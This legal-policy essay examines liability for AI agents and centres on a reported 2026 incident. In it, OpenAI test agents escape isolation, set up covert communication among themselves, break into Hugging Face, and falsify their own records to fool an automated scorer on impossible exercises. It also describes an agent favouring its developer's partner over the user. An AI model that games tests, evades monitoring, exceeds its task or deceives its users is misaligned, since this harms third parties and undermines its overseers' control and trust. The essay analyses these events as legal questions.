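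Much of their answer depends on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An airline's API might accept requests to search for flights, reserve a seat and pay, and refuse everything else, so an agent could not use it to change the price. Online shops already use such controls to do business with strangers and limit what bots can do, and American online retail is worth more than $1 trillion a year. Like circuit breakers, these controls have the advantage of running on somebody else's computer.

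It works less well when the agent doesn't use the API. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser as a person would. A shop can still refuse an order, but it may not know that an AI agent placed it. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that allegedly hid that it was an AI. Riedl and Desai call this a disclosure problem. In agency law, it matters whether outsiders know whom an agent represents, because they need to judge whether to deal with that person and whom to pursue if something goes wrong.

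Loyalty is harder to enforce with an API. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, so no spending control would stop it, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai argue that this training should also cover loyalty and disclosure. They call this approach soft law, meaning standards that the government doesn't directly enforce, so it relies on developers to train their agents to turn down deals that would make the developers money.

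Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a more ambitious proposal, which he calls speculative, in *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*. He would treat AI agents as tools, so that users are responsible for what their agents do, including crimes committed on their behalf. He would make an exception for an agent that wildly exceeded the scope of its "employment", as defined by the user agreement, the developer's hidden instructions and the user's request together. For example, a user would have a good defence if they asked an agent to book a flight and it kidnapped an airline executive's son to get free tickets.

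Most cases would be less clear, and Ball wants courts or arbitrators to settle them one at a time, as judges have done with human agents for centuries. He compares them to the case of a removal man who stops for packing tape, buys a lottery ticket at the same shop, and hits a parked car. Buying the tape was part of the job but buying the ticket wasn't, so a court has to decide whether the person who hired him should pay. Ball argues that nobody could anticipate all such cases in a statute. He is probably right, but case-by-case law develops only after people have been harmed and can afford to sue. Under his starting point, claims would also fall first on users, who can do less than developers to make an agent safer.

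### Several masters and no fear

*Agents Aren't Agents* presents the opposing case. Agency law assumes that people are tempted to put themselves first, and restrains them with the threat of losing money, reputation and sometimes freedom. These threats don't work on an AI agent, so any improvement in its behaviour has to come through the company that provides it.

Cheong and colleagues compare human and AI agents using the example of a house with a crack in it. The seller tells an estate agent to describe the house as well maintained. A human agent may refuse for fear of losing a licence or being sued by the buyer. An AI agent without safety training would write the false description. One with safety training would refuse, because its developer trained it not to help with fraud. That refusal may be more reliable than the human's, but it depends on what the developer decided to forbid. Riedl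 and Desai point out that malicious users may be able to get models that never had this training.

An AI agent's loyalty can also be divided between its user and the companies behind it. One company may train the model, another may host it and a third may build a product around it, and each adds instructions that the user may never see. Cheong and colleagues don't think developers should solve this by making the agent obey only the user, since it would then carry out criminal orders. They cite a proposal to place legal duties on the AI itself, but don't rely on it.

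Human agents, like AI agents, sometimes serve several parties at once. Kolt notes that trustees often act for beneficiaries with competing interests and must treat them impartially, and lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. But the client usually knows about these other duties, whereas an AI agent's user can't object to a hidden instruction to favour a partner company's products.

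The providers also write the contracts. Cheong and colleagues point out that companies can use terms of service to narrow their duties, cap damages and send disputes to private arbitration. Some professions have duties that no contract can remove. California, for example, licenses talent agencies and forbids them to divide their fees with employers. Most of the work people give to AI agents, such as managing email or writing sales messages, has no such rules. The provider's control over the contract is a problem for Ball's proposal, because the user agreement would help define the scope of the agent's employment.

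The scope of employment is an awkward concept to apply to AI. Courts ask whether an employee's misconduct was foreseeable and whether it served the employee's own purposes. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned wheels on the wall of a dry dock and partly sank the dock. The court made the government pay because sailors returning from shore leave could foreseeably cause damage. An AI agent rarely has purposes of its own, so Cheong and colleagues think it more natural to treat everything it does as part of the job and hold the provider fully responsible.

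This brings them closer to their opponents than their criticism of agency law suggests. They agree with Desai and Riedl that a software agent is not a legal agent, and with Herbosch that companies should pay for at least some of the harm. The two sides disagree mainly about which company or user should pay, and how easily it can avoid paying. Kolt suggests asking who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Under that test, the developer or the business that deployed the agent would usually pay, and an individual user only sometimes would.

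### Whether making the principal pay is enough

An AI agent's indifference to punishment matters less if the company behind it wants to avoid paying for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent, restrict it or keep it away from work it does badly. The company doesn't need to know how to make the agent loyal, as long as it can recognize when the agent isn't loyal and give it other work.

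How well liability prevents harm depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for. Suppose that harm of size *H* occurs with probability *p* each year, that victims recover their losses with probability *q*, and that the company has assets worth *A*. The company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected annual bill is *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *A*. A company that cares only about money won't spend more than this on prevention.

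The formula works poorly for both small and very large harms. If an airline's chatbot costs 200 customers a year $650 each, the total harm is $130,000. But if only one customer in twenty claims, the airline expects to pay $6,500, and a better chatbot may not be worth the money. Now suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up expects to pay at most $500,000. It would not spend $2 million to remove the risk, although everyone else would be better off if it did.

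Both problems also arise with human staff, and lawmakers have partial remedies. Group lawsuits let customers with small claims sue together, and compulsory insurance makes money available beyond a company's own assets. An insurer that has to cover $1 billion will also ask what the agent can do before setting a price. These remedies would improve the company's incentives even if the threat of punishment had no effect on the agent.

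Employees who can refuse to take part in a fraud provide a second layer of deterrence. If a company replaces them with AI agents, fines don't restore that layer, because they still have to influence the managers who stand to profit. Safety training may replace some of the employees' refusals, but only if the managers can't choose a model without it.

Liability also does little when the principal already wants to prevent the harm and can't. The victim at Summit Bridge was the company's own executive, so making the company pay for the blackmail would have given it no new motive to prevent it. Cheong and colleagues imagine a literary agency whose AI agent defames rival authors. The agency fears lawsuits and invests in monitoring, but it may still fail to prevent the defamation because nobody yet knows how to make language models fully reliable. It could stop using the agent, but its competitors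 might keep using theirs.

Making a company pay for its AI agent's mistakes is therefore a reasonable substitute for deterring the agent in everyday work, where the mistakes are limited and a solvent company can correct them. The company should have to pay for these mistakes even when it has been careful, as it does for its employees' mistakes. Payment is a weak substitute when the harm could exceed what the company owns, when the company itself intends the wrong, or when the agent could act beyond the company's power to stop it.

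## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and the law on hacking and negligence

Liability gives a company a reason to restrain its AI agents, but the company can only act on what it knows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until nine days after it began. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or wanted them to, so it is hard to apply hacking law, which mostly punishes people who meant to break in. Negligence law is easier to apply because it makes people pay for harm they should have taken more care to prevent.

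### What OpenAI's agents did

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models, data and code. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in an environment designed to keep the agents off the internet, and it switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

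According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained access to the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. They copied four private code repositories and collected internal login credentials. They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face machine.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning on its premises for six days. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000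 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents developed a hierarchy that nobody had given them. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Agents placed holds on shared resources and vetoed each other's plans. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded others that were near the end of their runs to try experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but help everyone else. The system often worked, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

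The agents apparently broke in to get a better test score. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the answers.

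The evidence is stronger for the timeline than for the motive. The records were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the records also contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments. But OpenAI's own report also describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the exercises.

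OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, shut down at the same moment, probably because of some unrelated process. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model.

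OpenAI could switch the agents off once it knew about them, so this was not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. But that ability did not help Hugging Face while OpenAI saw no reason to use it. Stopping the agents also did not undo everything they had done. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access there.

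Other incidents make the attack look less like a one-off. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions agents that targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and reports of attempted break-ins at the US Department of Commerce and the SEC. Anthropic's misconfigured tests resemble the failure at Knight Capital, where people set the software up wrongly, whereas at OpenAI the agents themselves worked to get round the limits.

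### Compared with a plot by employees

People also cheat on tests they can't pass honestly. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers realized that a new diesel engine would not meet American emissions limits, so they designed software that recognized official tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Like OpenAI's agents, they divided up the work, hid it from the tester, and meant to pass a test rather than hurt anyone. Some engineers objected, but the scheme ended only in 2015, after outside researchers had measured the exhaust on the road. People in an organisation can therefore fail to report a plot for years.

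Even so, a human ringleader could not have recruited people the way the agents recruited each other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. If someone asked 533 colleagues to help break into another company, and each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is about 0.5% (0.99^533). This assumes that colleagues decide independently, and the Volkswagen case shows that people who work closely together may not. But copies of one model are much less independent than colleagues, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of the others.

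According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. At least one agent declined because it judged the work malicious. The alerts that reached OpenAI's staff in June and July came from monitoring tools, not from agents acting as whistleblowers.

The agents expected the scorer to disqualify cheats, and they responded by trying to hide their cheating instead of stopping. At least 20% of the agents investigators studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, apparently to fool the scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. Arbel and colleagues may be right that competent agents avoid conduct that would do them more harm than good. But an agent can also reduce the expected penalty for breaking a rule by making the breach harder to detect, as people often do.

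Investigators have one advantage with AI agents because the agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked. Volkswagen's engineers left e-mails, but no running record of their thoughts. But reading the agents' records is expensive. The six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a court-appointed expert might not get the same access.

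Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. American judges also sent an engineer and a manager to prison. Prosecutors could obtain these prison sentences because particular people had meant to deceive the regulator, whereas at OpenAI the closest thing to criminal intent was in the software.

### Why intent is hard to prove

The main United States law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and victims can sue for certain losses. To sue, a victim usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Hugging Face could probably show losses of that size easily.

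Proving intent would be harder. Some parts of the CFAA cover damage that a hacker causes recklessly or even accidentally, but only if the hacker got into the computer on purpose. Under these provisions, someone is guilty if they break into a hospital's network to look around and crash it by mistake, but not if they never meant to enter it, however careless they were.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had no malicious intent, and that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". A lack of malice would not be a defence for a human hacker, because a curious teenager who breaks into a bank's computer still intended to get in. OpenAI has a better defence, which is that no human intended the access.

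American courts usually attribute to a company the intent of an employee who was doing their job. The employees who launched the tests meant the agents to attack practice targets. Prosecutors could try to show wilful blindness instead of intent. The Supreme Court has defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack, but the company's account suggests that they underestimated the problem rather than avoided finding out about it, though internal messages could show otherwise.

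If 700 people had written what the agents wrote, a prosecutor would have had an easy case. The agents planned the break-in and recognized that it was outside their task, whether or not they had intentions in the full philosophical sense. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor cannot use that reasoning against OpenAI unless somebody at the company was thinking the same thing. The statute works poorly when an agent is misaligned and its owner is merely careless, though it works normally when a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank, because the criminal has the intent.

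### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit became the first American appeals court to decide whether an AI agent's use of a website counts as access by the agent's developer. The case concerned the shopping agent that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising. The agent, which the judges called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

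In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought this refusal was decisive, even if customers had let the Assistant into their accounts.

The appeals court cancelled that order on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean people and companies. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one accessing Amazon (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation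 could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an AI browser.

This makes sense for a shopping agent. A shopper who asks for the cheapest kettle on Amazon intends to visit Amazon, and the Assistant helps with the clicking. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reproduces a passage in which the judges wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of the user and Perplexity's servers. The judges also wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. Amazon can still restrict AI shopping through its terms of service. On August 18, according to FindLaw, it asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case.

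The Hugging Face attack differed in almost every respect that mattered to the judges. No user asked the agents to visit Hugging Face, and they ran on OpenAI's computers rather than through a customer's browser. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might reach a different result for such a system. The ruling could therefore make it easier to argue that OpenAI "accessed" Hugging Face, because if an agent is a tool and nobody else was using it, the company running it is the obvious user.

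But calling the agent a tool makes intent no easier to prove. A farmer whose tractor rolls through a neighbour's fence has damaged the fence with a tool, but not on purpose. The law firm ZwillGen reads the opinion to mean that an AI agent cannot itself intentionally access a computer. If so, an intrusion that no human intended may count as access by the company, but not as intentional access by anyone.

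The line between a user's responsibility and a developer's is also unclear. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. The brokers ran the software, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning they might have been the proper defendants. Goldman expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, and to hold it responsible once that help passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

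### Judging conduct instead of intentions

Ayres and Balkin address the problem of intent in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs have no intentions in the legal sense, so the law should judge them by objective standards, which concern what someone did and how risky it was. A court might presume that an AI agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or require it to meet a standard of reasonable care. The people and companies that design and use the agent would be held responsible.

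Courts have long judged people in a similar way. In an 1837 English case, a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent person, regardless of what he had been thinking.

A court could compare OpenAI's agents with a human security tester told to find one particular flaw in one program. A competent tester who got stuck would say so rather than break into another company to find out how the client marks the test. The agents fell short of that standard, so OpenAI would have to pay even if its own staff had been careful, much as an employer pays under vicarious liability. Alternatively, the court could ask whether OpenAI was careful enough in building and supervising the agents, in which case Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's staff were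 careless.

Objective standards are better suited to compensation than to punishment. Making a careful company pay for damage spreads the loss, and an insurer can cover it. Criminal law, however, usually reserves serious punishment for people who knew what they were doing. Ayres and Balkin's approach therefore fills most of the legal gap for compensating Hugging Face, but less of it for prosecuting anyone.

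### Negligence and the warnings at OpenAI

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm that the law compensates. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank, with nobody aboard to raise the alarm. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that a precaution is owed if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the size of the loss.

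Under the formula, a warning can make it negligent to carry on. Suppose that pausing the tests for two weeks would have cost OpenAI $3 million, and that a break-in at another company would do $40 million of damage. These figures are invented. If the chance of a break-in seemed to be 5%, the expected loss was $2 million, less than the cost of pausing, and OpenAI could reasonably carry on. If a warning raised the chance to 20%, the expected loss became $8 million, and carrying on would be negligent. The same reasoning applies to any company that learns its agents are misbehaving.

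Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings at OpenAI. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal system. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

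OpenAI has a defence. After the July 5 discovery, its staff took the compromised system offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the flaws they had found and told the supplier. The agents then used a different, previously unknown flaw. In the formula, *P* is really the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of harm. If a two-week pause would only have cut the chance of a break-in from 20% to 15%, the pause was worth $2 million, and OpenAI did not have to spend $3 million on it.

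The defence is weaker if the claim is that OpenAI should have taken cheaper precautions. OpenAI had closed the agents' way out, but many of them were still working on impossible exercises, which gave them a reason to look for another. OpenAI's report acknowledges that its incident leaders did not yet appreciate the significance of the messages between agents, and that guardrails already used in its released products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Some of these guardrails had to be off for the tests to measure the models' full abilities, but a monitor that alerted a person without blocking the agent would not have spoiled the results. If such a monitor had cost $200,000, it would have been worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of a $40 million loss by more than half a percentage point.

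OpenAI could also argue that it followed normal industry practice. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932 from tug owners who had lost barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but he held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That principle matters for AI because the industry is so young that its customs are a poor guide to safety.

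Hugging Face might still lose on other grounds. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse compensation for financial losses, such as staff time, when nobody was injured and no physical property was damaged. OpenAI could also ask a court to reduce any damages because the agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Neither argument would help OpenAI much if its agents had shut down a hospital and injured patients.

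Judges and juries rarely put numbers into Hand's formula, and they could hardly do so reliably for a new technology. A jury also knows that the accident happened, which makes it seem more predictable than it was. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Still, negligence is the existing tool that best fits the attack, because it doesn't require proof that anyone intended it.

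### Faulty products, escaped tigers and the FTC

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, thinks a simpler rule would do. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he argued that AI agents are products and that their makers should pay for the harm faulty ones cause. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley compared the July incident to failures that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries.

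Product liability covers manufacturing defects, dangerous designs and missing warnings. A company can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. For a dangerous design, many American courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which involves much the same weighing of costs and risks as Hand's formula. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

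This would help someone who bought an AI agent that wrecked their business, but it fits the Hugging Face attack badly. Product liability normally applies to things a company sells or distributes, and most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone.

Strict liability, an older rule, fits better. The keeper of a tiger has to pay if it escapes and hurts someone, however strong the cage was. American courts apply similar liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and could extend it to testing hacking agents with their safeguards off. They might refuse, because the rule usually covers an activity only if it threatens serious harm even when people take reasonable care, and OpenAI's report suggests that more care could have prevented this attack.

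Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. On September 30, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The FTC can act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. The FTC has used this power for years against companies with poor data security, and it does not have to prove intent. But it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

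### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would change hacking law directly. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as making both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil cases. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the main terms of the AI Agent Accountability Act:

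- The CFAA would apply to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent was capable of it.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

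The provision on developers would remove most of the difficulty in the Hugging Face case, because a prosecutor would not need to find anyone who intended the attack. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The trial would be about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. The evidence would be much the same as in a negligence case, including the June alarm and the decision to resume testing on July 7.

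The provision on operators is less clear. To be reckless usually means to know about a serious risk and ignore it. MeriTalk's summary describes the agent as reckless, so a court would have to attribute a state of mind to software that the Ninth Circuit calls a tool. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying, in a newspaper article before the announcement, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court could apply this version with familiar evidence, such as whether a user had ignored the developer's warnings.

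The most serious objection is that the bill could send people to prison for carelessness. Murphy wants this, and has said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison. American law has some precedent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses, although he had not intended this and had delegated the cleaning. But he was fined $250, and a long prison sentence for failing to anticipate what an AI agent would do is much harder to justify, particularly while nobody has settled which safeguards are reasonable.

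Testimony from Chris Painter, the president of METR, suggests that this will be difficult to settle. He told the senators that agents work so fast, and in such numbers, that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A jury would have to decide whether relying on that monitoring was reasonable or whether the company should not have run the agents at all.

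The bill might also discourage tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer that measures how well its model can hack creates proof that it knew about the ability. The words "had reason to know" limit this problem, since a developer could not escape liability by refusing to test a model that was obviously good at programming. Lawmakers could limit it further by protecting companies that test in properly isolated conditions and report what they find. They would need to word the protection carefully, because a company can wrongly believe that its conditions are isolated, as OpenAI did.

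Companies can also use contracts to shift the cost. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by the provider's AI. Such a term may decide which of the two companies pays in the end, but it can't normally take away the rights of a victim who never agreed to it, or protect anyone from prosecution. It could still leave a small business with the bill for mistakes by an agent whose workings it couldn't check.

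The bill's political prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. President Trump argues that new restrictions could hold back American technology. Hawley also opposes AI companies' proposals for an exemption from competition law that would let them cooperate. The September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, and the bill had apparently not passed by November 9, when Dickinson Wright wrote about what would happen if it did.

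## Controlling the agent through the company that builds it

A law like Hawley and Murphy's would mostly apply after an AI agent had hacked somebody. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that put duties on developers beforehand. Courts and regulators can pressure a developer even if nobody can punish its agent. But so far these laws mainly require disclosure, and they mostly leave developers to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or run.

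### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses and how it decides whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

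A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon such as a bioweapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

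SB 53 also bars developers from punishing an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter, except any director accused in them. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who discovers a danger has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking and so may not cover a report about a dangerous but legal experiment.

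New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), it was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors.

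The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it must assess every such model for four dangers, including loss of control and cyberattacks, and must hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. The maximum fine for breaching the Act's requirements for these models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

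### Whether the laws covered the 2026 break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face was the first large test of SB 53, and the law apparently didn't apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer. A prosecutor could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI could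 reply that cheating on a test doesn't show a greater risk of a catastrophe, such as one that kills 50 people.

Nobody outside the companies and the government can tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. No penalty under SB 53 for the break-ins had become public by mid-November 2026. European regulators were also badly placed to act, because the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on August 2, three weeks after the attack. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release, and most of the attacking agents ran on one of those.

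California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. He announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or misleading business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

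The lawsuit has already brought out information that SB 53 did not. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. People eventually stopped the agents, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks or of losses of control in the strict sense. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

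OpenAI disputes the case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts have used nuisance law against companies that promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing.

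Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. The total depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, but courts can also count the number of misleading statements or people misled. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on this basis, at $1,250 a violation. The other remedies Bonta seeks may matter more than the penalties. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

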